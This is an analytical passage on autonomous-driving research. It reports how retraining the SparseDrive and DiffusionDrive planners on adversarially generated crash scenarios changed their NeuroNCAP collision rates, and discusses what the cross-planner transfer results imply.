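Seyam and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether different planners fail for the same reasons. They generated 50 attacks against each of two planners and paired each attack with an escape path that began after a one-second delay and stayed at least 4 metres from the attacker. They then retrained both planners on each set of 50, mixed with ordinary nuScenes data, and compared the results with retraining on other kinds of added data. The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs except in the first row.

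| Additional training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The ego vehicle recovering from drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

The researchers changed only the planning layers, so the features from the unchanged perception layers must have contained enough information to avoid the crashes that disappeared. This is stronger evidence against missed detection than a count of detected vehicles. Recovery from drift helped only a little, which suggests that the planners' own drift was not the main problem in these short scenarios.

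DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on attacks aimed at it, but by only 6.7 points after training on attacks aimed at SparseDrive. SparseDrive's rate fell by 15.8 points after training on its own attacks and by 12.3 points after training on DiffusionDrive's. Apparently, most of what SparseDrive needed to learn was common to both planners, but most of what DiffusionDrive needed was missing from the attacks on SparseDrive.

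Each planner improved most from its own set of attacks, so the results can't be explained by one set being more instructive for both planners. Similarity to the test doesn't explain DiffusionDrive's result either, since SparseDrive's attacks, with their head-on approaches, were closer to NeuroNCAP's scenarios than DiffusionDrive's cut-ins were. DiffusionDrive seems to have learned something more general than how to handle one type of scenario.

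DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 30.8% after training on another planner's attacks, and Seyam and colleagues found the same rate when they trained it on scripted vehicles paired with the same kind of escape path. A crash found on one planner is therefore a reasonable guide to where another might fail, but retraining on it may not fix the other planner. The evidence comes from only two planners and one closed-loop simulator, and DiffusionDrive's collision rate after training on its own attacks had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points between runs.

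The scripted scenes also show how hard it is to infer the cause of a crash from an improvement. Seyam and colleagues changed only the response that DiffusionDrive had to copy in each scene. Its collision rate was 34.3% with paths from a learned expert, 33.1% with full braking every time, and 30.8% with the computed escapes. Full braking every time doesn't show the policy which hazards require it, yet it lowered the collision rate by 4.4 points, compared with 6.7 for the computed escapes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the policy braking more readily, which would prevent some crashes whatever their original cause. A tester can check this by running the retrained policy on the same scenes without the other vehicle to see whether it still brakes.
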